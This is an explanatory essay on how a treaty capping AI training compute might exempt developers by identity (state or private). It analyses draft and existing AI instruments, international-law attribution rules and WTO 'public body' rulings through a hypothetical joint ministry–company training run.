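# Military-civil fusion, government contracting and AI exemptions based on who trains a model

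## What an exemption based on the developer's identity is

Under a treaty limiting AI training, states would restrict how large an AI model anyone may train. An AI model consists mainly of numbers, called parameters or weights, and its abilities come from the training run, the computation that sets or adjusts those numbers. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. By 2025, training a well-known model typically took more than 10^24 FLOP. The treaty could cap the FLOP in one run, require permission for runs above some lower figure, and send inspectors to the data centres that house the specialised chips used for training.

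Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a treaty, article by article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. They would rather limit models by what the models can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they limit computation instead, which inspectors can count. Their definition of a training run includes later adjustment of a finished model as well as the first long computation.

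Governments that negotiate a rule of this kind will probably want exceptions. An owner-based exemption frees a training run from the rule because of who the developer is, such as a state body or a private company. A use-based exemption frees an AI system because of what someone uses it for, such as national defence. Suppose a defence ministry trains a model to schedule hospital beds, and a private company trains one to pick out targets for artillery. An owner-based exemption for state programmes would cover only the hospital model, while a use-based exemption for defence would cover only the artillery model.

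An owner-based exemption can cover either state programmes or private firms. Governments that do not want foreign inspectors near military work would be expected to exempt state programmes. An exemption for private firms can come about by omission, because a treaty binds states and reaches companies only when each state passes a law or uses some other power over them. Scher and colleagues cite the act that the US Congress passed in 1998 to bring American firms under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its amendment of the Clean Air Act after the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. If drafters write only "each party shall not train" and add nothing about the companies inside each party's borders, they exempt private firms, even if they don't mean to.

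An exemption for state programmes gives companies a reason to pass as part of the government, while an exemption for private firms gives ministries a reason to buy their models from companies. The same joint project could be presented as governmental or private to qualify for either exemption.

How much damage an exemption does depends on the agreement's aim. Scher and colleagues want to prevent artificial superintelligence, and hold that a single breakout by anyone would defeat that purpose. On that view, no class of developer can safely be exempt. An agreement that only sought to slow the race, or to make large runs visible, could still work with a few exempt programmes. It could not easily work if private companies were exempt, because a small number of developers, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable models (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose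 AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*).

### Six roles and a running example

An exemption based on the developer's identity assumes that a training run has one developer. Often it does, and a single company raises the money, buys the chips, hires the staff and keeps the result. But the work splits into at least six roles that different organisations can hold: paying for the run, owning the chips, employing the engineers, supplying the data, directing the run and keeping the weights. Directing the run means deciding what to train, when to change course and when to stop. Keeping the weights means, in practice, having the model.

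Later sections return to the following hypothetical case. A company's engineers train a model with 10^26 FLOP in a data centre on government land. A ministry pays 40 per cent of the cost. Some of the training data is classified, and both the company and the ministry keep the weights.

The project's size places it among serious efforts. Schwab and colleagues note that California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 state law on the safety of frontier AI, sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips need about a week for 10^22 FLOP. At that rate, 10^26 would take sixteen thousand chips ten weeks, and at the 2025 price they give, the chips alone would cost around half a billion dollars. A foreign intelligence agency would have a fair chance of noticing a building with that many chips, but it would find it much harder to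 tell from outside whose training run it was.

| Role | Who holds it in the running example | Which way it points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paying | Company 60 per cent, ministry 40 per cent | Mostly private |
| Owning the chips | Unknown; the government owns only the land | Open |
| Employing the engineers | Company | Private |
| Supplying the data | Presumably the company, with a state body behind the classified part | Mixed |
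| Directing the run | Unknown | Open |
| Keeping the weights | Company and ministry | Both |

The two unknowns are deliberate, because an observer who knows who owns the land can't be certain who owns the machines, and a contract may give the ministry a say over the run without anyone outside learning of it. Even if both facts were known, whether the run counts as private or state would depend on which role the drafter chose as the test. The run is private if the test is who paid the majority of the bill or who employs the engineers. It is a state run if the test is whether any state money or classified data was involved. If the test is who keeps the weights, the run is both, which doesn't help someone who has to decide whether the ceiling applies.

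The example is realistic, because American national laboratories already work with frontier AI companies, and China has a declared policy of military-civil fusion, which joins its civilian and military technology, industry and research.

### Three tests of stability

For an exemption to stay within the limits that its drafters intended, it should pass three tests.

The exemption should clearly cover or exclude each training run, so that two competent lawyers with all the facts of the running example would agree on whether it applies. A clause that exempts "state programmes" without defining the phrase fails this test, because the table above supports either reading.

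The other parties should be able to check whether a developer has state status, which is harder than deciding it. Satellites and power meters can reveal a large data centre, but the party claiming the exemption holds the documents that show the split of payments, the terms of the contract and the chain of command. Classified data makes checking harder still, because the state is least willing to reveal the fact that would best support a claim to state status. A party could then claim the exemption without evidence, and its rivals would have to decide whether to believe it.

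Finally, the status should be hard to change. If the ministry in the example raises its share of the funding from 40 to 51 per cent, a majority-payer rule turns a private training run into a state one, even though the engineers, chips and training code stay the same. A developer that can gain the exemption by amending a budget will do so whenever the exemption is worth more than the amendment costs.

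The tests tend to conflict. A mechanical rule, such as a percentage of funding or the title to the land, gives a single answer that an auditor could confirm, but it is easy to satisfy on paper. A rule about who really directs the run is harder to satisfy, since someone would have to hand over real control, but outsiders would struggle to check it and lawyers would argue over borderline cases. A distinction based on identity can still work. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives special standing to "nuclear-weapon states", which Article IX defines as states that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That definition passes all three tests because it rests on a public event with a fixed date, which no government can now arrange. But it sorts a small number of countries, whereas each training run is new and its owners can arrange it to fit the treaty's wording.

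### How three existing texts treat the developer

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes almost no distinction based on ownership. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity" involved, so the same rule applies to a private arms company and an army's own laboratory. *Recital 24*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that public international law is the better framework for the use of lethal force and that national security remains the sole responsibility of the member states.

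The recital also covers systems whose use changes. If someone uses a military system for civilian or police work, even temporarily, it comes under the Act, and the entity using it that way must make sure it complies. When an army adopts a civilian system, that use is out of scope. A system intended for both kinds of purpose from the start is in scope, though the Act does not apply to the armed forces' use of it for defence. In the running example, this last rule would cover any system that the company and the ministry put on the market for both commercial and defence customers. Such a system would be in scope because its purpose is not "exclusively" military, a test that gives a clear answer where the 40 per cent share did not.

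The clause is hard to adapt to a training agreement, though, because it depends on marketing, service and use, which all come after training. Schwab and colleagues observe that a model acquires its capabilities in training and passes them on to every system built on it, so no single application reveals them. When a FLOP ceiling has to apply, the model may have no definite use, or many, so the parties would have to judge a declared intention. If the owners of an exempt military model later sold it to hospitals, the AI Act would require compliance only from then on, which would be too late for a rule meant to stop the training run. The Act shows that legislators can write a defence exemption without asking who owns the developer, but not that such an exemption would work for training.

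The second text does sort developers by their relation to the state. The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no ceiling on training. Article 3(1)(a) requires each party to apply it to the activities of public authorities and of "private actors acting on their behalf". The duty is weaker for other private actors, where Article 3(1)(b) requires a party to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. The party declares whether it will apply the main obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures". Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* links this treatment of public and private actors to the setting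 in which states negotiated the treaty.

This is a mild form of the owner-based exemption that favours private firms. The firms are not exempt, but their governments have much more discretion over how to regulate them. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the measures for private actors may be administrative or even voluntary. Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a record kept by the Dutch government, shows that the declarations so far differ. Norway will apply the full principles to private actors, the European Union will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other appropriate measures. The same company could therefore have different duties in Norway and Ukraine for the same work. A party may also change how it treats its whole private sector at any time by amending its declaration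 in a letter to the Secretary General.

The running example is hard to classify under the convention. The explanatory report, which by its own terms is not an authoritative interpretation, defines a public authority as any entity of public law at any level, together with any private person who exercises official authority. It extends "on their behalf" to companies that work under a contract with a public authority, and mentions procurement. The ministry's 40 per cent presumably comes with a contract, which suggests that the company acts on the ministry's behalf. But the company pays the other 60 per cent and keeps the weights for its own business, and the report sets no share at which a joint project becomes the state's. One could argue that the convention applies in full to part of the run, but only if that part can be identified.

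Other provisions may make the argument pointless. Article 3(3) excludes research and development on systems not yet made available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most training happens at that stage. Article 3(4) excludes national defence, and under Article 3(2) a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests. The explanatory report confirms that this holds whatever type of entity carries out the activities. The convention's use-based exemptions therefore override its owner-based distinction.

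Article 3(2) is a little narrower than the "blanket exemption" described in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), a commentary on the legal blog Opinio Juris. The article presupposes that exempt activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The explanatory report limits the exception to activities that actually relate to national security, and the convention still covers dual-use systems to the extent that their intended uses are unrelated to national security. The concern about the exception's breadth still holds, though, because the party that claims the exception is also the one that knows what the system is for.

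The convention is not yet a working example either, because it needs five ratifications to take effect, three of them from Council of Europe members, as Irish Tech News reported when the first states signed. The Dutch record lists 21 signatories, including the United States but not China. The European Union ratified in May 2026, and the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) lists Bosnia and Herzegovina's ratification on 28 October. That makes at least two ratifications, and the Council of Europe's list for November shows no more up to the 9th.

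The draft by Scher and colleagues is the only one of the three texts that would restrict training itself, and it has no owner-based exemption. Article I requires each party not to develop superintelligence and to prevent its development within the party's borders and jurisdiction. Under Article IV, a party may not conduct a training run above the thresholds or permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct one, so the same rule applies to an army, a ministry, a university and a start-up.

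The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and, for models that existed before the agreement, further training above 10^23 FLOP. Developers must report any run above 10^22 FLOP in advance, with all the code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. The running example is 100 times the 10^24 limit, so its ownership makes no difference. Clusters with more capacity than sixteen H100 chips must also be kept in declared, monitored facilities, regardless of who bought them.

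The draft allows exemptions based on the activity rather than the developer's identity. A technical body may authorise them for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, some of them above the main ceiling, and the United States and China can each veto its decisions. A model's purpose is hard to judge before the model exists, so the draft relies on case-by-case approval and continued oversight.

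The scope clause does well on the three tests, mostly because it leaves no status to dispute or change. Its drawback is how much it requires of governments. In a smaller version of the running example, at 10^23 FLOP with the same classified data, the ministry would have to give the technical body's staff supervised access to all of the training data, and the body could deny the run if the ministry refused. For classified material, the notes to the draft rely on access logs and protections against copying. It is doubtful that a defence ministry would accept this from a body answerable to its main rival. That is the best practical argument for an owner-based exemption, because states that would never sign a treaty opening their own programmes to inspection might sign one that exempted them. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

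In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a further understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of these steps limits training. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described disputes over AI chips and export controls as unresolved, with the leaders' next meeting due in December.

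No binding limit on training is in force, so no developer has an exemption that negotiators would have to take away. Drafters still have to decide whether to write one, and which of the six roles it should depend on. If they want to separate state developers from private ones, they could start from the way international courts have long decided when a company's conduct counts as the conduct of a state.

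## When international law counts a company's conduct as the state's

In international law, the rules of attribution decide when a person's or company's conduct counts as the state's. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, collected these rules in its Articles on State Responsibility, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts rely on them, and the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court for disputes between states, regards the central ones as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. The Commission explained each article in a commentary, which the UN has republished with later decisions that cite it.

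Private conduct is not the state's unless an exception applies. Four of the exceptions could bear on an AI developer.

### State organs

Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is the conduct of the state. Organs include ministries, armies, courts, parliaments, and provincial and town governments. Everything an organ does in its official capacity counts, even a commercial act such as signing a contract. Under Article 7, this is true even when the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions.

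The ministry in the running example is an organ of the state, so its part in the project counts as the state's conduct. The company's engineers carry out the training run, so the run would count as the state's conduct only if the company were an organ too.

Lawyers would look first at domestic law, but it does not settle whether a body is an organ of the state, because some legal systems have no list of organs and a state cannot escape responsibility by denying official status to a body that in fact acts as one. Government ownership is not decisive either. In 1985, a tribunal hearing claims between Iran and the United States considered Bank Tejarat, an Iranian government-owned bank that had taken control of a building. The tribunal found that the bank had neither acted on the government's instructions nor performed governmental functions.

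The International Court of Justice (2007) confirmed in its Bosnian Genocide judgment that a body without official status can still count as a state organ if it acts in "complete dependence" on the state. The Court wanted to stop states from acting through bodies whose independence is fictitious, but it called such cases exceptional. A shell company might qualify if all its money, staff and orders came from the ministry, but a company that pays 60 per cent of the bill and has a business of its own would not.

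The answer would also change if the ministry's own laboratory trained the model, or if parliament passed a law that made the company a government agency. The second possibility is a problem for an exemption for state-trained models, because a state could extend the exemption to a company by passing such a law. Under the commentary, a body that domestic law names as an organ is accepted as one without difficulty. The Commission had little reason to guard against states that claim too many organs, because its concern was states that hide them.

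### Companies with governmental authority

Article 5 covers a body that is not a state organ but that domestic law empowers to exercise "elements of the governmental authority". As Maddocks notes in the *Virginia Journal of International Law*, the Commission intended this to include private entities that take the place of state organs. One example is a security firm that guards prisoners and has legal power to detain and discipline them. The body's conduct counts as the state's only while it is using its public power. If a railway company has police powers, an arrest by its officers is an act of the state, but a ticket sale is not.

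A body can exercise public power at its own discretion, so its conduct can count as the state's without proof that the state controlled the particular act. The size of the state's shareholding is not decisive either.

Training a model does not look much like exercising public power. The company in the running example does for the ministry what it could do for any large customer, and it does not arrest, tax or license anyone. Its clearance to handle classified data makes no difference, because a law that merely permits an activity does not give public power to those who carry it out. The company might be exercising public power if a statute gave it the task of building the country's military models in place of a defence laboratory and made it answerable to the government for that work.

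Even then, competent lawyers could disagree, because the Commission did not define "governmental". It left the meaning to depend partly on each society's history and traditions, and partly on what the powers are, how and why the state confers them, and how accountable the body is for their use. One country may regard military software as the state's own work, while another has always bought it from suppliers. Identical training runs could then count as state conduct in one country but not in the other, which would make the test a poor basis for an exemption that is supposed to mean the same thing to every party.

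### Instructions, direction or control

Article 8 applies when a person or company acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the specific conduct at issue. The work need not be governmental. A typical case is a state that recruits private people as auxiliaries, or sends "volunteers" into a neighbouring country.

This makes directing the run the most important of the six roles, and in the running example we don't know who did it. The run would probably be the state's if the ministry ordered the company to train this model at this size, but it would remain private if the ministry provided money and data and left the decisions to the company. Many real contracts would fall between these two cases. For example, a contract might specify what the finished model must do and when the company must deliver it, but leave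 the amount of computation to the engineers. One lawyer could argue that the ministry ordered a run of 10^26 FLOP, and another that it ordered only a finished model.

A company might also do more than the ministry asked. If the ministry ordered a run of 10^25 FLOP and the company used ten times as much, a court would ask whether the excess was incidental to the task or clearly went beyond it. But if the ministry had effective control of the run, the run would still count as the state's conduct even though the company had ignored an instruction.

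A state's ownership of a company does not by itself make the company's conduct the state's. International law generally treats a company as separate from its shareholders, unless the company is a device for fraud or evasion. When a state-owned Iranian oil company seized property, the Iran–United States tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran, because there was no proof that Iran had used its shareholding to direct it. In other cases, a company's conduct was attributed to the state because the state had used its ownership or control to achieve a particular result. A government that bought 51 per cent of the company in the running example would therefore not make its training runs the state's. A run might count as the state's if the government used its votes to order it, which is harder to arrange on paper than having the government pay most of the cost.

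### The dispute over how much control is enough

The usual test is "effective control", which comes from the International Court of Justice's 1986 decision in *Nicaragua v. United States*. The United States had financed and supported the contras, armed groups that were fighting Nicaragua's government, and Nicaragua wanted the Court to treat everything the contras did as American conduct. The Court held the United States responsible for its own planning, direction and support. But it found no clear evidence that the United States controlled the contras "in all fields", and it refused to attribute their violations of humanitarian law to the United States in general. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the violations took place. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) notes that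 the Court considered it insufficient to finance, organise and equip a force, select its targets, and plan an operation as a whole.

In 1999 another court, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, adopted a less demanding test. The tribunal tried individuals for crimes in the Yugoslav wars, and the test came from its appeal judgment in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. The judges had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was an international conflict, which depended on the link between Belgrade and the Bosnian Serb forces. They saw no reason to require a high degree of control in every situation. They held that "overall control" was enough, meaning that the state financed and equipped a force and also helped plan and supervise its military operations. This did not require proof that the state had directed each operation. The judges found that Belgrade had overall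 control, and they considered the same test suitable for state responsibility.

The International Court of Justice rejected that last step in 2007. Bosnia and Herzegovina had sued over the genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995, when Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men. Belgrade had given those forces considerable military and financial support, including salaries for some of their officers. The court held that the salaries did not automatically make the officers organs of the Yugoslav state. The Bosnian Serb leaders had also disagreed with Belgrade over strategy, which showed that they had some real independence. The court found no proof that Belgrade had ordered the massacres or had effective control of the operations in which they took place, so it did not attribute the genocide to Belgrade.

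The Court rejected the looser test, overall control, for several reasons. The criminal tribunal judged individuals, so it had not needed to rule on the responsibility of states. Overall control might be a good way to decide whether a war is international, but the test for state responsibility can be different. And a state is responsible only for its own conduct, while overall control stretches the required connection between that conduct and the state's responsibility "almost to breaking point". Bosnia argued that genocide deserved a broader assessment because it consists of many separate acts. The Court replied that the rules do not vary with the nature of the wrong unless states have clearly agreed on a special rule. By the same reasoning, the dangers of AI training would not justify a looser test unless a treaty set one.

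To see how far the tests diverge, suppose the ministry in the running example approves the company's annual plan and sends officials to a monthly review, while the company's chief scientist decides when to start, change or stop the training run. The comparison is only an analogy, because the overall-control test was for armed forces.

| Test | What the state must have | Likely result for the run |
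| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete dependence | A company that is merely its instrument | Private, because the company has its own money and business |
| Overall control | A part in planning and supervision, besides money and equipment | State, because of the annual plan and the monthly reviews |
| Effective control | Control of the particular operation | Private, because the chief scientist directs the run |

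If the ministry's officials could order the chief scientist to stop or change the run, and did so, the last result would probably change too. A court applying the effective control test would also have to decide what counts as one operation. The company might direct the first long computation, and the ministry might direct a later adjustment on classified data. If the court looked at each separately, it could find that the same model was private in origin but revised by the government.

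Scholars have recently applied these rules to states that use AI weapons, an easier case than a company that trains a model with a ministry's help. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) argue that when a military cyber command uses such a weapon, Article 4 is enough to attribute the act to the state, because the command is a state organ. Article 8 applies only if the state works through an outsider. They add that the weapon's autonomy changes neither analysis, since neither depends on whether a person or a machine performed the act. The same should hold for training. Even if software made most of the decisions during a training run, lawyers would still ask which organisation had set it to work and could overrule it.

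### Conduct that the state adopts later

Article 11 covers private conduct that the state later "acknowledges and adopts" as its own. The best-known example is the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. The International Court of Justice did not treat the militants' initial attack as an act of Iran, but it held that the occupation became one after Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities approved it and decided to continue it.

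A state's approval of private conduct is not usually enough to make the state responsible for it. Governments often welcome things that private people have done, and the Commission did not want every such statement to create responsibility. The state must clearly and unequivocally identify the conduct and adopt it as its own, in words or through its behaviour. It may adopt only part of the conduct. When the adoption is unqualified, there is good reason, according to the commentary, to treat the conduct as the state's from the beginning.

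The training run in the running example would therefore not become the state's conduct if a minister congratulated the company on its new model. It probably would if the government formally declared that it accepted the whole run as its own act, even if the company had directed every step and finished the run months earlier. Read this way, Article 11 would let a company train a model first and find a government sponsor afterwards.

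States rarely abuse Article 11, because adopting someone else's wrong means accepting responsibility for it. Under an exemption for state programmes, however, declaring a company's training run to be the state's own would bring a benefit. The state would still be responsible if the run had breached any other obligation, but a government that wanted the model would probably accept that risk. Drafters who borrowed the articles would have to leave out Article 11, or accept a declaration only if the government made it before training began.

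### Why the rules are hard to borrow for an exemption

The Commission wrote the articles to decide who is responsible for a wrongful act, and it warns in its commentary that they do not define the state for other purposes. Viñuales, in *Attribution of Conduct to States in Investment Arbitration*, likewise separates attribution for state responsibility from attribution for other purposes, and discusses special rules that treaties create. Negotiators can write such a rule or copy the Commission's wording into their treaty, but if they copy the wording, they will be using it for a purpose with different demands.

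One difference is that a court attributes an act to a state after it has happened, with evidence to examine, while inspectors would need to know whether the ceiling applied before a training run began. Bosnia brought its case in March 1993 and received its judgment in February 2007, whereas the run in our example would take about ten weeks. Inspectors could read a contract in advance, but effective control depends on what people do during the operation. A ministry might never use its contractual right to direct the run, or it might give orders by telephone without having that right.

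The articles also grew out of disputes in which states denied a link, but a state seeking an exemption for its programmes would assert one. This helps drafters, because the party that asserts a fact before the International Court of Justice must prove it. A treaty could likewise require a government to prove that it controlled a training run or lose the exemption. But the government would hold the evidence, as with any claim to state status. Malik and colleagues describe the same problem with Stuxnet, a cyber operation discovered in 2010. They regard the technical evidence of its American and Israeli origin as strong, yet no public record identifies the unit or commander who authorised it. The state that deploys such a system can always establish internally who gave the order, but outsiders may never be able to. A government could also produce convincing orders for a training run that a company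 had really directed.

The choice between effective and overall control would affect the two kinds of owner-based exemption in opposite ways, so a test that suits one is likely to be wrong for the other. If a treaty exempted state programmes, effective control would keep the exemption narrow, because a ministry would have to direct each training run, not just pay for it. If the treaty exempted private firms, the same test would make the exemption very wide. A ministry could finance the run, supply the chips and help plan the project, and the run would still count as private as long as the company directed it. Overall control would bring many of those runs under the treaty, but it would let more joint projects qualify for an exemption for state programmes.

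### The duty to prevent private conduct

A state can break international law in connection with private conduct even when that conduct is not attributed to it. If private people storm an embassy, the host state is not responsible for their attack, but if it failed to take the necessary steps to protect the building, it is responsible for that failure.

In the Bosnian Genocide judgment, the Court held that Belgrade had broken its duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent the genocide, even though the genocide was not attributable to it. The duty required a state to use all the means reasonably available to it, but not to succeed. What a state had to do depended largely on its capacity to influence the people concerned. Belgrade's close political, military and financial links with the Bosnian Serb leaders were not enough to make the genocide attributable to it, but they helped to prove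 that it should have acted. It must have known of a serious risk, and it had not shown that it did anything to prevent the genocide. It could not excuse itself by arguing that its efforts would have failed.

The Court limited this reasoning to the Genocide Convention and noted that duties to prevent differ from one treaty to another. A treaty on AI training would have to state its own duty. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues forbids each party to permit a prohibited run by any entity within its jurisdiction. In the running example, the government would break that rule if it allowed a private run, and would break the ban on training by the party itself if the run were the state's. A government has far more power over a data centre on its own land than Belgrade had over an army in another country, so it would struggle to claim that it could do nothing.

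Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI development, even without a new treaty. They derive it from the right to life and from the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delay when the possible harm is serious and irreversible. The duty would cover private developers, because it concerns how states must respond to a threat to life and not only how their own organs may act. But the argument depends on courts accepting the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law, and Druzin, Boute and Ramsden acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact contours. A court that accepted the argument would still have to go much further to derive a specific FLOP limit.

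Attribution would still matter under a duty to prevent. A government that had done everything it reasonably could to detect and stop prohibited runs would not breach that duty if a company hid one, but it would have no such defence if the run were attributed to it. Remedies may also differ. The Court awarded Bosnia no compensation for the failure to prevent the genocide because it could not conclude with enough certainty that action by Belgrade would have averted it. Drafters could remove most of the difference by requiring each party to guarantee that no prohibited run takes place, but governments may be reluctant to promise this when companies can hide runs from them.

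An exemption for state programmes would undo much of this simplification. The training run in the example would be lawful if it counted as the state's, but if it counted as the company's, the state would have breached its duty to prevent it. The parties would then have to settle attribution before they could tell whether anyone had broken the treaty.

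## How trade law decides whether an enterprise belongs to the state

For about twenty years, trade lawyers have argued over whether a company that makes and sells goods for money is private if the government owns most of it. An owner-based exemption would raise much the same question. The answer matters in trade law because, under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures, a subsidy exists when "a government or any public body" makes a financial contribution that benefits the recipient. If the subsidy favours particular enterprises and injures an industry in the importing country, that country may charge a countervailing duty, an extra tariff that offsets the subsidy.

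Suppose a steelmaker sells steel below the market price to a factory that makes pipes for export. If the steelmaker is private, the importing country must prove that the government directed or entrusted it to make the sale. The agreement uses the term "public body" for an entity outside the government proper whose conduct counts as the government's. If the steelmaker is a public body, the sale itself is a contribution by the state. The importing country still has to show that the factory benefited and that the help was not open to everyone, but it doesn't have to prove that the government ordered the sale.

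Trade law applies the label "public body" to a company, whereas the Articles on State Responsibility mostly deal with particular acts. With a label like this, AI inspectors could classify a developer before a training run began, without finding out who directed the run. But every later run would have the same status, so if a public body trained one model for the army and another to sell advertising, an exemption for public bodies would cover both.

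### Majority ownership and the 2011 test

In 2007 the US Department of Commerce began investigating woven sacks, off-road tyres and two kinds of steel pipe from China. The manufacturers had bought steel, rubber and petrochemicals from companies majority-owned by the Chinese state, and some had borrowed from state-owned banks. Commerce classified the suppliers and banks as public bodies, and the United States imposed duties in 2008. China challenged the duties at the WTO in dispute DS379.

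In earlier cases Commerce had considered five factors: government ownership, government presence on the board, government control over the company's activities, whether the company pursued government policies, and whether a statute had created it. This time it asked the suppliers only about ownership, and treated a majority shareholding as sufficient. A WTO panel, which hears a dispute first, agreed that any entity under government control was a public body. The United States argued that a company's status should depend on its nature, because a test based on its activities could make it public for one transaction and private for the next. It also warned that a narrower test would let a government avoid responsibility by acting as a shareholder and giving orders in private.

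The Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panels, rejected the ownership rule. In *United States – Anti-Dumping and Countervailing Duties (China)* (2011), it defined a public body as an entity that "possesses, exercises or is vested with governmental authority". The agreement uses the word "government" to cover both governments and public bodies, so the judges reasoned that the two must share an essential feature, which they took to be the authority to perform governmental functions. They found support in the clause under which a public body can direct a private company, since it could hardly do so without some authority of its own. This reading matched the core of Article 5 of the Articles on State Responsibility, although the judges did not base their decision on that article.

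An investigator can prove that a company has governmental authority in several ways. A statute that expressly grants it may settle the matter quickly. Without one, the investigator can point to the company's sustained practice of performing governmental functions, or to evidence that the government exercises "meaningful control" over the company and its conduct. A majority shareholding does not prove meaningful control. If there are many formal signs of control and the government also uses that control in practice, the investigator may infer that the company exercises governmental authority.

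The judges rejected the warning about secret orders. They held that courts must interpret treaties in good faith and so cannot choose a reading by assuming that a party means to evade its obligations. The subsidies agreement also has a safeguard, the clause on private companies that act under government direction. Drafters of an AI agreement who expect states to disguise their developers as private companies would need to write a similar safeguard, because a court might refuse to supply one.

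The state was the majority owner of both the suppliers and the banks. Commerce lost on the suppliers because it had relied mainly on ownership, but won on the banks, where it had more evidence. China's Commercial Banking Law required banks to lend "under the guidance of State industrial policies". A 2005 OECD report had found that the government appointed the chief executives of the state-owned banks and that the Communist Party had significant influence over the choice. Commerce also cited the banks' poor risk management. The Appellate Body held that this evidence supported Commerce's finding, but did not say whether it would have reached the same conclusion itself.

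### A mining company with a 98 per cent state shareholding

India brought the next important case, DS436, over American duties on its steel. Commerce had classified NMDC, an Indian mining company, as a public body. The Indian government owned 98 per cent of NMDC, appointed two of its thirteen directors and had to approve seven others. NMDC's website described the company as under the "administrative control" of the steel ministry. The panel concluded that the government meaningfully controlled NMDC and upheld Commerce's finding.

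In December 2014 the Appellate Body rejected the panel's reasoning. It described the shareholding, the appointments and the website as "formal indicia of control", which were relevant but did not show that the government used its control or that NMDC performed governmental functions. The panel had also neglected evidence of NMDC's independence. Indian policy gave the company a special status, with more freedom over investments and staff, and Indian officials had told Commerce that NMDC handled all commercial matters itself. According to the American Society of International Law, press coverage of the ruling reported that Commerce had been wrong to call NMDC a public body.

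By the same reasoning, an AI developer could be 98 per cent state-owned and still count as private if it ran its own commercial affairs. Under an exemption for private firms, the ceiling might not apply to its training runs. The United States had proposed a test that would prevent this, under which a company would count as a public body if the government controlled it so fully that it could use the company's resources as its own. The Appellate Body accepted such control as evidence of governmental authority but not as a substitute for it.

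### The compliance ruling and the separate opinion

China started a wider dispute over American duties, DS437, in 2012, according to Third World Network. After the 2011 ruling, Commerce replaced its ownership rule with a longer analysis, the Public Bodies Memorandum, and used it to reconsider its findings about Chinese suppliers. China objected that Commerce still had to connect each company's governmental function with the particular transaction under investigation, such as a sale of steel.

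In *United States – Countervailing Duty Measures (China)* (2019), the Appellate Body rejected China's argument that the particular conduct at issue must be connected to a government function. Such a connection is needed when a private company acts under government direction, but once a company is a public body, all its conduct counts as the state's for this purpose. The European Union had suggested an exception for a company with two clearly separate lines of business, which might be a public body in only one of them. An AI company with an independent defence division could fit that description. The majority also refused a new American request to define public bodies by meaningful control, because this would confuse evidence of governmental authority with the authority itself.

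China therefore failed to overturn Commerce's public-body findings. It had also complained that Commerce still relied on ownership or control alone and had ignored relevant evidence. China had made these complaints conditional on winning its first argument, so the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest tribunal, did not consider them. Seven years after the dispute began, it had not decided whether the evidence about these suppliers was good enough.

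One of the three judges agreed with the result but not with the test. According to NCCU (2019), a Taiwanese university, the ruling does not name the judge. In a separate opinion, the judge called the 2011 definition the "original mistake" and argued that later rulings had repeated the definition while adding criteria that undermined it. On this view, a company could be a public body if the government was able to control it or its conduct to convey financial value. Investigators would still have to examine each case, but they would not always need to prove governmental authority. The office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) quoted the opinion to other WTO members in August 2019.

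According to the separate opinion, Commerce had collected hundreds of pages of evidence on the Chinese steel industry, including industrial plans, state control over board appointments and government-managed mergers. Commerce used this evidence to argue that Chinese steel prices were too distorted to serve as a benchmark for measuring the subsidy. The majority ruled against Commerce on that point because the agency had not sufficiently explained how the interventions affected prices. The judge who wrote separately thought the evidence deserved a proper examination. In an AI case, a national plan that named a developer might likewise show that the government took an interest in the developer without showing that it controlled the developer's training runs.

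### Definitions that count shares, votes and directors

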